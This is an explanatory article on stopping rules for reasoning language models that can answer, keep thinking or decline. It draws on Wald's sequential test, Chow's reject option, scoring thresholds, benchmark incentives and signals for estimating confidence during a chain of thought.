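# Stopping rules for AI reasoning that include the choice to decline

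## The three choices and what each is worth

In statistics, a stopping rule is a procedure for deciding when to stop gathering evidence and act on it. The same problem arises with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. A model writes this chain in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes time and costs money, and a longer chain often but not always leads to a better answer. At any point in the chain, there are three choices: submit an answer, keep thinking, or decline, which means stopping without submitting an answer. In papers, declining is also called "abstaining" or "rejecting". A budget policy is a rule for choosing among the three, whether the model or a separate program applies it.

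### One question from start to stop

Suppose someone asks a reasoning model how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. The model might start by adding the 333 multiples of 3 to the 200 multiples of 5, which makes 533. It then subtracts the 66 multiples of 15, which were counted twice, and gets 467. That would be correct if the question had ended at "3 or by 5". Next it subtracts the 66 again, because numbers divisible by both should not count at all, and gets the right answer, 401. It may stop there, or it may reread the question, interpret "or" differently, and go back to 467.

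So the answer depends on where the chain ends. Many systems set a token cap, a limit on the tokens a model may generate for one question. If the model reaches the cap when the total is 467 and the system then asks for a result, the forced answer is 467. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) set budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens on 30 competition mathematics problems. When the budget ran out, they inserted the marker that closes the model's thinking. When the model would have stopped early, they appended the word "Wait", and it continued. They were varying test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question rather than the computation used to train it.

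The example also shows the difference between two probabilities. The current-answer probability is the chance that the model's answer is right if it stops now, and the final-answer probability is the chance that its last answer is right if it continues to the end. If the model stops at 467, its answer is wrong, though it may well have been about to correct itself. At 401 it has the right answer but could still change it to a wrong one. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowing When to Quit* that the decision to give up on a chain should depend on whether its last answer will be right, and they criticize methods that check intermediate answers instead. They also note that wrong chains tend to be longer than right ones, so a system that lets every chain run to its end spends the most tokens per question on the ones it gets wrong.

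### Keeping on and giving up

The mathematics of such decisions goes back to Abraham Wald, who worked on industrial quality control at Columbia University during the Second World War. In Wald's sequential test, an inspector examines items from a batch one at a time. After each item, the inspector can pass the batch, fail it, or examine another item, depending on how the evidence so far compares with two thresholds. Of these three choices, only the first two end the test, so the inspector cannot stop without judging the batch.

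Declining came from a different problem. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, let the machine refuse to name a character at all. VisionBib's *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, a bibliography, credits his 1957 paper *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Function* with introducing rejection into classification. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) Chow described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between how often a system errs and how often it rejects. His machine had the opposite gap to Wald's inspector: it could give up, but it could not ask for another look. (The vocabulary is a trap here. To "reject" in Wald's setting is to reach a verdict against a hypothesis. In Chow's it is to withhold one.)

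Statisticians have since included the option to make no decision in their own tests. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (Wang and Boukai, 2025) compares the side effects of two treatments as patients arrive, and adopts a proposal Berger, Boukai and Wang made in 1997. The test uses the Bayes factor, a ratio of how well the data fit two rival hypotheses. It rejects the hypothesis under examination if the ratio is below a lower cut-off, accepts it if the ratio is above an upper cut-off, and returns "make no decision" if the ratio is in between.

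A reasoning model with a limited budget needs both Wald's option to continue and Chow's option to decline. The model stops and answers when its confidence is high, and stops and declines when success looks unlikely. Otherwise it keeps reasoning.

### The threshold for answering

The value of continuing to reason depends on what the model could choose later and on the cost of the tokens it would use before then. Answering and declining are easier to value, so we first assume that the model must choose between them immediately.

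Let a right answer be worth 1. A wrong answer costs λ, the error cost, and so is worth −λ. Declining is worth r, the decline value. If the current answer is right with probability p, submitting it is worth on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Answering is at least as good as declining when this is no less than r, and solving for p gives

p ≥ (r + λ) / (1 + λ).

| Setting | Error cost λ | Decline value r | Answer when p is at least |
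| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam Odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jeopardy Odds | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| High-Stakes Odds | 20 | 0 | 20/21, about 0.95 |
| Jeopardy Odds with a useful fallback | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The names in the top three rows come from Jurayj and colleagues, who took the middle one from the wagers in the last round of the quiz show. In the High-Stakes row, one error cancels twenty right answers, so a model breaks even when it gets one answer wrong in every 21.

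The decline value, r, is the value of what happens after the model declines to answer. For Davidov and colleagues, a human expert or a more capable model then takes over the question. Suppose a person would get 80% of such questions right, at Jeopardy Odds, and charges the equivalent of 0.4. Handing over is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is the last row of the table. Davidov and colleagues score a wrong answer as 0, so λ = 0 and the confidence threshold for answering is r. The decline value can also be negative. If a refusal causes harm, say r = −0.5 at Jeopardy Odds, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.25. Jurayj and colleagues acknowledge such cases but leave them aside.

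This is Chow's rule in different units. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* presents his model in terms of losses, where the classifier abstains when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from rejecting. Relative to a right answer, declining loses 1 − r and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ, so the rule is to decline when (1 − p)(1 + λ) > 1 − r, which is the inequality above reversed. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so λ = 1 with r = 0.2 gives the same threshold as λ = 1.5 with r = 0.

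*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses a special case of this equivalence. Deducting 3 points for an error and giving 75% credit for declining both make it optimal to answer only when more than 75% sure. In general, a penalty of λ matches a credit of λ/(1 + λ), and a threshold t matches a penalty of t/(1 − t). (Its preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 instead of 3.) Going from 75% credit to a 3-point penalty multiplies every difference in score by four. If the model also loses points for each token of thinking, whoever sets the policy has to multiply that deduction by four as well, or the model will think for longer than before.

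### Measuring a policy that can decline

All of this assumes p is known. In practice the policy has only an estimate of p, and the rule is no better than that estimate. Imagine a model that answers 100 questions and gives each answer one of three confidence levels. Each row below adds a confidence level to the ones above it. The last five columns describe a policy that submits every answer at that level or higher and declines the rest. Declining is worth 0.

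| Confidence | Questions | Right | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong-submission rate | Points at λ = 0 | Points at λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 20% | 90% | 2% | 18 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 30 | 60% | 80% | 12% | 48 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 10 | 100% | 58% | 42% | 58 | 16 |

Coverage is the share of all questions on which the model submits an answer. Selective accuracy is the share of submitted answers that are right, which is 48 out of 60 in the middle row. The wrong-submission rate is the share of all questions, including declined ones, on which the model submits a wrong answer, so in the same row it is 12 out of 100. Selective accuracy alone is easy to game, because a model can reach 100% by answering one easy question and declining everything else. Jurayj and colleagues therefore use scores that penalize errors. At λ = 1, the cautious policy in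 the top row and the policy that answers everything both score 16 points, while the policy that follows the 0.5 threshold scores 36. At λ = 20, even the model's surest answers fall below the 0.95 threshold, so its best policy is to decline all 100 questions.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. The imaginary model is perfectly calibrated. Of the 20 answers it gives with 0.9 confidence, 18 are right, and its lower confidence levels match just as exactly. Kalai and colleagues trace the strict definition to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who framed it for weather forecasters. For every t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days when the forecast chance of rain is t.

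If the model overstated its confidence in its 40 weakest answers as 0.6 instead of 0.25, it would submit all of them under the rule at λ = 1, and the score would fall from 36 to 16. Calibration does not guarantee a good policy, though. A model that put 0.58 on every one of the 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated overall and would also score 16, because its confidence would not distinguish the answers worth submitting from the others. A good policy needs confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones and matches the actual chance of being right, as the threshold assumes.

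### Why ordinary benchmarks reward guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, report plain accuracy, which is right answers divided by all questions. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so λ and r are both 0. The threshold is then 0, and the best policy is to answer every question. The λ = 0 column of the table shows this case, in which the model that submits 42 wrong answers scores highest.

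Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes. Declining always scores 0. Every question has some response that would score 1, and if the list of possible responses is finite, at least one of them has a nonzero chance of being that response. Giving it therefore beats declining on average, however small the chance. They also reviewed ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, but the scale's wording suggests that admitting ignorance may score below a fair reply with factual errors.

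The researchers ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show how this changes a ranking. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined only 2.6%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but its selective accuracy is about 21%, against 43% for GPT-5-mini. At λ = 1, o4-mini loses 56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini loses 5, so declining every question would have scored better than either. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should never abstain, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from declining more, not from knowing less.

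Developers who add a way to decline face the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, while its score at λ = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

Their remedy is to write the scoring rule into the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when they do. They concede that real users rarely state a threshold, which makes a test without one closer to ordinary use. It is also unclear how much a stated penalty affects what models do. The four models in their study did decline more as the threshold rose, but at error penalties of 3 and 9 all of them still scored worse than a model that declined everything. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold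 Compliance*, ran the same kind of test on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by only 0.8 percentage points.

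## The best stopping rule when declining is allowed

The threshold (r + λ)/(1 + λ) determines whether a model should answer or decline if it must choose immediately. If the model can also keep thinking, it has to compare the score it expects now with the score it expects later, after subtracting the penalty for the extra tokens. The simplest version of this problem that mathematicians have solved completely is Wald's test, which has no option to decline.

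### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The test decides between two hypotheses, H0 and H1, from observations that arrive one at a time. After each observation, the tester computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of everything seen so far if H1 is true, divided by its probability if H0 is true. If the observations are independent, each new one multiplies the ratio by that observation's own likelihood ratio, so the tester needs to track only one number.

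Before starting, the tester sets two error rates, α for accepting H1 when H0 is true and β for accepting H0 when H1 is true. The tester accepts H1 when the ratio reaches about (1 − β)/α, accepts H0 when it falls to about β/(1 − α), and takes another observation while it lies in between.

Any sequence of observations that ends with the ratio at or above the upper threshold A is at least A times as probable under H1 as under H0. The total probability of all such sequences is therefore also at least A times as large under H1. That total is 1 − β under H1 and α under H0, so 1 − β is at least Aα. The ratio usually overshoots A only slightly, which makes 1 − β and Aα nearly equal and A about (1 − β)/α. The same argument with the hypotheses swapped gives the lower threshold.

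Suppose a model can run independent checks on a yes-or-no question, each giving the right verdict 70% of the time. Every "yes" multiplies the ratio by 7/3 and every "no" by 3/7, so the ratio depends only on how far one verdict leads the other. With α and β both at 0.05, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. A lead of three gives a ratio of 12.7 and a lead of four gives 29.6, so the model stops at a lead of four. It is then wrong 3.3% of the time, less than the permitted 5% because 29.6 overshoots the threshold of 19, and uses 9.3 checks on average. A model that fixed the number of checks in advance and went with the majority would need 19 checks to match that error rate.

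Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests that keep to the same two error rates, whichever hypothesis is true. *Optimal Sequential Procedures with Bayes Decision Rules* (Novikov, 2008) restates this result. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and follow the same distribution, and that one of the two hypotheses is exactly right. If neither is, minimizing the number of observations is a different problem with a different solution. If a question is so hard that each check is right only half the time, Wald's test runs for 16 checks on average and gives a verdict no better than a coin toss.

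### Adding a token price and the option to decline

Wald fixed the error rates and minimized the number of observations, whereas a budget policy usually starts by assigning one penalty to each observation and another to each error. Novikov connects the two approaches with Lagrange multipliers. A tester can find the shortest test within given error limits by minimizing the total penalty, as long as the penalties lead to those same error rates.

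With prices in place, we can write down all three choices at once. Let s be the state, meaning the question and everything the model has written so far. Let p(s) be the current-answer probability and c the token price of the next step, on the scale where a right answer is worth 1. V(s) is the average score from here on if the model always makes the best choice:

V(s) = max{ p(s)(1 + λ) − λ,  r,  −c + E[V(s′)] }

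The first term is the value of answering now, and the second is the value of declining now. The third is the value of continuing, where s′ is the state after the next step and E averages over that step's possible outcomes. V appears on both sides because the value of continuing depends on what the model does after that step, which may be to continue again.

A token cap makes the equation solvable. At the cap the model cannot continue, so V is the larger of the first two terms. Those values determine V one step before the cap, which determines V two steps before it, and so on back to the start. Novikov proves that this backward calculation yields the best rule when the choice is only between stopping and continuing, and then removes the cap by letting it grow without limit. In practice people solve such equations on a grid. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating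 Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, studied how monkeys and humans judge the direction of moving dots. They divided belief into 500 levels and time into steps of 5 milliseconds, and worked backward from a time so late that they could assume a decision had already been made.

If many questions share one budget, the price c may include not only the computing bill but also the reward a token could have earned on the next question. Drugowitsch and colleagues account for this by subtracting the decision-maker's average reward rate for each unit of time spent. That rate depends on the policy, so they guess it, solve the equation, and adjust the guess until the value of starting a new trial is zero.

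Recent papers on language models use parts of this equation. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of answering now with the value of continuing, but doesn't include the option to decline. Davidov and colleagues include that option but don't penalize token use.

### Steady evidence: decline at once or never

Suppose again that the model faces the yes-or-no question, with checks that are right 70% of the time, no limit on the number of checks, a penalty of 0.02 per check and λ = 1. Let b be the probability the model assigns to yes.

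We can work out the shape of V without finding the best policy. For any fixed policy, the average score is b times what it scores when the answer is yes, plus 1 − b times what it scores when the answer is no, which is a straight line in b. V(b) is the highest average score any policy gets at b, so its graph is the upper edge of these lines, which makes it convex (bowl-shaped). V never falls below r, because the model can always decline, and declining is best exactly where V equals r. If declining is best at two beliefs, convexity keeps V from rising above r between them, so declining is best there too. The beliefs at which declining is best therefore form a single interval, if there are any.

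If the two kinds of error are equally bad and the checks are equally reliable either way, the bowl is symmetric and the interval where the model should decline is centered at b = 0.5. A model that starts with even odds should therefore decline before running any checks if that interval exists, and otherwise it should never decline.

In this example, the best test without declining is to stop at a lead of four. The answer is right 96.7% of the time, for an average score of 0.935, and subtracting 0.187 for the checks leaves 0.748. If r is below 0.748, the model should run the test and never decline, however long the verdicts stay level. If r is above 0.748, it should decline immediately. Checking first and declining later does no better, because raising r by 0.01 adds the full 0.01 to the value of declining now but less to the value of checking first, since only some runs return to a tie. A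 tie after 40 checks also leaves the model where it began, because the verdicts have cancelled out and the next check is as informative as the first.

In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, Epstein and Ji (2019) prove the same result for evidence that arrives continuously. Their decision-maker can take one of two uncertain bets or a safe option, and each unit of time spent watching a noisy signal reduces the payoff by a fixed amount. If the payoffs are symmetric and the decision-maker has no initial preference between the bets, they take the safe option only if it is best not to watch the signal at all.

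Their theorem also covers someone who considers a range of probabilities instead of a single one and judges every plan by its worst case. A small change in that range can then determine whether the person starts gathering evidence. In their numerical example, the safe option is a bet at even odds. A decision-maker who puts the chance of one hypothesis between 48% and 52% gathers evidence, while one who puts it between 47.5% and 52.5% gathers none. A designer who has only a rough idea of a model's chances could face a similarly abrupt change.

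### What makes a late decline rational

Real policies do decline partway through, and they can be right to, because the result above depends on several conditions that often fail.

The assumption that usually fails first is that the number of checks is unlimited. Suppose declining is worth r = 0.6. This is below 0.748, so a model with no cap would never decline. Now suppose it is allowed only two checks. The verdicts agree 58% of the time, and the model, now 84% sure, answers. The other 42% of the time they disagree, and it declines, because answering would be a coin toss worth 0. After deducting for the checks, this plan is worth 0.612, slightly more than declining immediately. The model should therefore start checking, even though it will often end up declining.

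Confidence here means confidence in the leading answer, so it is at least 50%. A policy has an upper exit, where confidence is high enough to answer, and may have a lower exit, where confidence is low enough to decline. The two exits can be well apart far from the cap, but at the cap they meet at the one-shot threshold, which is 80% in this example.

A lopsided starting belief can also make a model decline late. Suppose there is no cap but r = 0.8, so a model that starts at even odds should decline at once. The table shows the value of each choice at the confidence levels the model can reach.

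| Confidence in the leading answer | Answer now | Decline now | Run another check | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.780 | Decline |
| 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.798 | Decline |
| 0.845 | 0.690 | 0.800 | 0.832 | Check |
| 0.927 | 0.854 | 0.800 | 0.881 | Check |
| 0.967 | 0.935 | 0.800 | 0.923 | Answer |

A model that is already 84.5% sure, perhaps because it has seen many similar questions, should run a check. If the check contradicts its answer, its confidence drops to 70% and it should decline. Under this rule, it declines 46% of the time. Epstein and Ji explain that evidence is worth gathering when one option starts out ahead, because a short run of evidence may be enough to decide between that option and the safe one.

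For reasoning models, the most important condition is that the strength of the evidence is known. Epstein and Ji conjecture that their result would fail if the decision-maker also thought it possible that neither bet was better than the other, and a small example supports this. Suppose half of all questions are so hard that a check is right only 50% of the time, and the model cannot tell which questions these are. A tie is then evidence that the question is hard. After ten checks that split five to five, the chance that the question is easy has fallen from 50% to 29%, and after twenty that split evenly, it is 15%. With r = 0.2, the model should start checking, since even the crude plan of answering at a lead of three is worth 0.27. But if the verdicts stay level for long enough, the remaining checks are probably worthless and the model should decline.

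### A search that may be hopeless

Many questions are more like searching for something that may not exist than weighing evidence for yes or no. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the model can solve a given problem. If it can, it finds a solution at a rate of 0.2 per thousand tokens, or after 5,000 tokens on average. The model recognizes a solution when it finds one, and until then it has nothing worth submitting. Each thousand tokens reduces the payoff by 0.02.

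Each stretch without a solution makes it less likely that there is one to find. By Bayes' rule, after t thousand tokens without success the chance that the problem is solvable is

P(t) = 0.6e^(−0.2t) / (0.6e^(−0.2t) + 0.4).

In the next short stretch of thinking, the model finds a solution at a rate of 0.2 × P(t) per thousand tokens. A solution is worth 1, but submitting it means giving up the chance to collect r, so the gain is 1 − r. The model should continue as long as 0.2 × P(t) × (1 − r) exceeds the penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, which is true when P(t) is above 0.1/(1 − r).

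| Tokens so far | Chance the problem is solvable | Gain per thousand tokens, r = 0 | Gain per thousand tokens, r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| 3,000 | 0.45 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| 6,000 | 0.31 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| 9,000 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 13,000 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

The gain falls to the penalty of 0.02 after about 13,000 tokens if declining is worth nothing, and after about 9,000 if declining is worth 0.5.

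Looking one step ahead is enough here because P(t) can only fall until a solution appears. If the next thousand tokens aren't worth using, no later ones are either, so a longer plan can't help. But looking one step ahead fails for the 70% checks. After one check the model is 70% sure, and answering is worth 0.4. A second check either raises that to 0.69 or produces a tie worth 0, which still averages 0.4, so a model that looked only one check ahead would answer after the first check and score 0.38 overall. Several more checks together can be worthwhile, though, and the test that stops at a lead of four scores 0.748.

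The example also shows that never quitting lowers the score substantially. With r = 0, quitting at 13,000 tokens solves 56% of problems, uses 8,000 tokens on average and scores 0.396. Letting every search run to 30,000 tokens solves 60% but uses 15,000 tokens on average and scores 0.299. With r = 0.5, quitting at 9,000 tokens scores 0.628, while running to 30,000 scores 0.499, slightly worse than declining every problem without reading it. The exact quitting point matters much less, since keeping the 13,000-token limit when r = 0.5 would still score 0.618.

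The best time to quit depends on the token price c and the decline value r only through c/(1 − r), so doubling the token price brings quitting forward exactly as much as raising r from 0 to 0.5. When r is above 5/6, the model should not start. If the solution rate is 0.1 instead of 0.2 and r = 0, the model should continue for longer, about 18,000 tokens, because failure so far is weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable. Quitting is justified by the growing probability that the problem is unsolvable, so if the problem were certain to be solvable, the model should never quit at these prices.

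The best policy here is to cap the number of tokens and have the model decline at the cap instead of forcing an answer, because the number of tokens used is all the model learns from before it succeeds. A fixed cap is not enough when the chain itself contains signs of progress. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* proves that no fixed depth can be optimal if, at the same depth, some chains would gain from another step and others would not.

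### Confidence thresholds that fall with time

In the search, unknown difficulty affects only the decision to quit, because the model is certain of any solution it finds. For other questions, it also affects how confident the model should be before answering.

In the dot experiments, the motion is strong on some trials and so weak on others that it is barely visible, and the viewer does not know which kind of trial it is. Drugowitsch and colleagues write x for the total evidence for one direction after time t. If the strength of motion varies across trials like a normal distribution with variance σ², the viewer's belief in that direction should be

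Φ( x / √(t + 1/σ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same x therefore supports less confidence the longer it took to build up, because slow progress suggests a weak signal. Another moment of viewing also shifts the belief less and less. The benefit of waiting shrinks while its price does not, so the viewer should settle for lower confidence as time passes.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, prove a related result for a person choosing between two goods. Someone who knows how much better one good is, but not which one, should use Wald's constant threshold. Someone who doesn't know the size of the difference either should require a gap between the two estimated values that shrinks toward zero over time. With a penalty of 0.05 per unit of time and the other constants set to 1, the paper's approximate formula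 for the threshold implies choosing at about 60% confidence at time 8 and about 54% at time 15.

Copying those numbers into a budget policy would be a mistake. Fudenberg and colleagues give two reasons why their threshold falls. New observations move a well-informed estimate less, and two goods that still look alike after a long time probably are alike, so choosing the worse one does little harm. The second reason does not apply to questions with right and wrong answers, where an error carries the same penalty λ however hard the question was. The dot task is a better model for these questions because only the strength of the evidence is uncertain. Fudenberg and colleagues expect thresholds to fall more slowly in such tasks, and they cite a 1962 result by Bather in which the threshold on accumulated evidence eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, compared with 1/t in their own model.

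Neither model includes an option to decline. Adding one prevents the threshold for answering from falling below the one-shot threshold, (r + λ)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 and r = 0.2, this minimum is 60%, so an AI might wait for 90% confidence early in a chain and accept 65% later, but it should never submit an answer at 55%.

A time limit also makes the threshold fall, even if the evidence is equally strong on every question. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, point out that a finite horizon is enough to lower the threshold when the penalty for each unit of time is constant. In one experiment in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), the best threshold stayed flat for most of the trial and then dropped quickly. Most participants also lowered their thresholds, but along a differently shaped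 curve.

The shape of a threshold is poor evidence that a policy is optimal, though. Fudenberg and colleagues show that almost any pattern of stopping is optimal under some penalty for continuing that varies over time. Drugowitsch and colleagues inferred the penalty that would explain the choices of two monkeys and six people, and found that it stayed constant briefly and then rose. This inference depends on assumptions about what the decision-makers believed. Also, in the 2018 model, the required gap between the estimated values always falls, but the matching threshold on the raw signal can rise for a while. A threshold that suits a calibrated probability may therefore have the wrong shape for some other score.

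Falling thresholds also affect how we should interpret the accuracy of a policy that chooses when to stop. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if a decision-maker's initial beliefs are correct, slower decisions are less accurate on average, although the decision-maker would be more accurate if forced to wait longer. Slower decisions are less accurate because harder cases take longer. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports data from professional chess that fit this kind of model. So an AI model's long reasoning chains may be wrong more often than its short ones even if the extra thinking did no harm.

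### Where a chain of thought breaks the assumptions

In all of these models, evidence arrives from outside. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) consider it reasonable, for many perceptual decisions, to treat the samples as independent draws from the same distribution given the true state. The steps in a reasoning chain are not independent in this way, because the model has the whole question from the start and writes each token in light of the tokens before it. If it misreads the question in the first line, it will probably repeat the misreading in every later check.

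In the extreme case, every check repeats the first verdict. Four agreeing verdicts would then bring the model to Wald's threshold with a computed confidence of 96.7%, while its real chance of being right was still 70%. It would submit answers worth 0.4 after calculating their value as 0.935. Separate chains on the same question are closer to independent samples, so they suit Wald's test better.

More thinking can also make the answer worse. In Wald's setting, an extra observation cannot lower the average score, before any penalty for taking it, because the tester can ignore it. A chain has only one current answer, and the next step may overwrite it, as when the model counting multiples of 3 and 5 went from the correct 401 back to 467. Answering now can therefore be better than continuing, even with no penalty for using tokens. A policy could store earlier answers, but it would still need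 a way to choose which one to submit.

The hopeless search assumes that the model can recognize a solution. That is realistic if the model can run its program against a complete set of tests or hand its proof to a proof checker. Elsewhere, a wrong answer may look just like a solution. Suppose that, on problems it cannot solve, the model produces convincing wrong answers at a rate of 0.05 per thousand tokens. An answer that appears at the beginning is then right 86% of the time, compared with 61% for one that first appears after 9,000 tokens and 46% for one that first appears after 13,000. At λ = 1 and r = 0, the model should decline rather than submit the answer found after 13,000 tokens.

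The three-way equation still holds despite all this. Novikov's proofs cover observations that depend on each other, but the best choice may then depend on the entire history instead of a single ratio. For a reasoning model, the history is the question and every token written so far, which is how Davidov and colleagues define the state. Under their rule, the model declines when the final-answer probability drops below r.

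That rule can make a model decline too early, because it doesn't account for the option to decline later. Let r = 0.5, let a wrong answer score 0 as in their paper, and take a chain whose final answer has a 45% chance of being correct. Suppose the next thousand tokens will either raise that chance to 90% or lower it to 0, with equal probability. Under the rule, the model declines now and scores 0.5. If it waited, it would finish the chain in the good case, for an expected 0.9, and decline in the bad case, for 0.5, which averages 0.7. Davidov and colleagues recognize this and call it the "option value of waiting". They prove that their rule does at least as well as a single decision at a fixed point in the chain, provided that chains that look bad before that point do not recover by the time they reach it.

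Without a penalty on tokens, however, the score never favors declining early, because a model could let every chain run to the end and decide then, with the most information. A penalty can make an early decline worthwhile, but in this example waiting is right as long as the penalty for the extra tokens is less than 0.2. To make that comparison, a policy needs to estimate the final-answer probability and how much it is likely to change in the next stretch of thinking.

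## What to measure while the model is thinking

A policy cannot observe either probability directly while a chain is running, so it has to estimate both from signals it can measure. Researchers have mostly tried five signals, and a designer's access to the model often determines which ones they can use. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) notes that commercial services do not reveal the token probabilities of a model's reasoning, and that several return only a summary of the chain.

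| Signal | Access it needs | Extra tokens | What it can estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in a forced answer | Power to end the thinking, plus token probabilities | A short answer at each check | Current-answer probability |
| Agreement among successive forced answers | Power to end the thinking | A short answer at each check | Current-answer probability, roughly |
| Probe on hidden states | The model's internal computations, plus labeled chains | None | Either, depending on the labels |
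| Rate of uncertainty phrases | The text of the chain or a summary | None | Either, after fitting to past chains |
| Token count | A running count | None | Either, after fitting to past chains |

### Forced answers

To get a forced answer without disturbing the chain, the system copies the text so far, adds the marker that closes the thinking and a cue such as "Final Answer", and has the model write a few more tokens on the copy. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this every 512 tokens on mathematics problems and allowed at most 48 tokens per answer. Without a cue, a small model gave no final answer at 69% of the 160 points where they closed its thinking, and tended to go back to reasoning instead. *SpecExit* (2025) reports that the cue "Final Answer is" works for mathematics but not for programming, where the model keeps generating extra tokens.

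Confidence in a forced answer usually means the geometric mean of its token probabilities, as in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) by Min, Vaccarino and colleagues. Suppose the system forces an answer from the model counting multiples of 3 and 5 when its total is 467, and the model writes the three digits with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Its confidence is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.87. Without the root, long answers would score low just because they have more tokens. For multiple-choice questions, *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026) uses only the probabilities of the option letters, rescales them to add up to 1, and takes the largest.

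Both numbers measure how readily the model writes that answer after that text. The answer may still be wrong, as 467 is. The DEER method stops the model's thinking when confidence in a forced answer is high enough. Its developers observed that Qwen3 models, which are open reasoning models, tend to be overconfident in these answers. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) followed up by comparing two variants of DEER. The one that stopped on confidence alone was less accurate than the one that stopped when the model closed its own thinking after writing a trial answer.

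Checking whether successive answers agree doesn't require token probabilities. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) ended the thinking after every sentence to get an answer, and stopped the chain once a set number of consecutive answers were identical. For one 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 35% to 38% on factual questions that need little reasoning. But it fell from 91% to 55% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 73% to 13% on the harder AIME problems. A likely reason for these drops is that neighboring sentences often belong to the same step of an argument. If the last step is to subtract 66 from 467, for example, the model could answer 467 several times in a row before it gets to the subtraction.

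Agreement is also uninformative when answers rarely change. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small model, changed its forced answer on only 32% of questions. On the other 68%, its forced answers agreed from start to finish, so agreement could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Min and colleagues describe chains in which confidence and agreement both pass their thresholds while the model is still exploring, so they force an answer only when a separate detector finds that the latest step repeats the one before it.

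Frequently forcing a model to give provisional answers can use more tokens than it saves. In Min and colleagues' comparison, DEER saved 23% of tokens on MATH-500 with one Llama-based model. On graduate-level science questions, the same method and model used about four times as many tokens as letting every chain finish. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) found that the tokens used for provisional answers can change which stopping rule uses the fewest tokens overall.

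### Probes on hidden states

For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from which it predicts the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and predicts something else, such as whether an answer is right. It adds almost no computation, but only someone who runs the model can use it. (Some papers also call a forced answer a "probe".)

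The labels in a probe's training data determine what it estimates. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used labels for whether the model's current answer was right. They cut each chain of reasoning at words such as "wait" and had another model find the intermediate answer in each piece and mark it right or wrong. The probe learned to predict that mark from the hidden state at the end of the piece. The average gap between the probe's predicted probability and the actual share of right answers was at most 0.10 in 21 of 24 pairings of model and dataset. But the probes did not always transfer well. For one 8-billion-parameter model, probes trained on easier mathematics had an average gap of 0.25 or more on AIME.

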